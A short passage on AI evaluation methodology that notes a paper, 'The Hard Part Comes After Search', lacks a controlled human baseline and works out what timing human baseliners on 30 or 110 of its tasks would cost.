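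Collecting new baselines is the expensive part of validation, but a paper can disclose that it has none, as *The Hard Part Comes After Search* does in acknowledging that it lacks a controlled human baseline. It estimates that timing one person on each of its 110 tasks, at three hours per task and $15 an hour, would cost $4,950 before fees. Timing one person on each of 30 randomly chosen tasks would cost about $1,350 at that rate, or $4,500 to $9,000 before bonuses at the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its baseliners. Thirty timings would be too few to measure a calibration slope precisely, but they would show whether the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two or a factor of ten.
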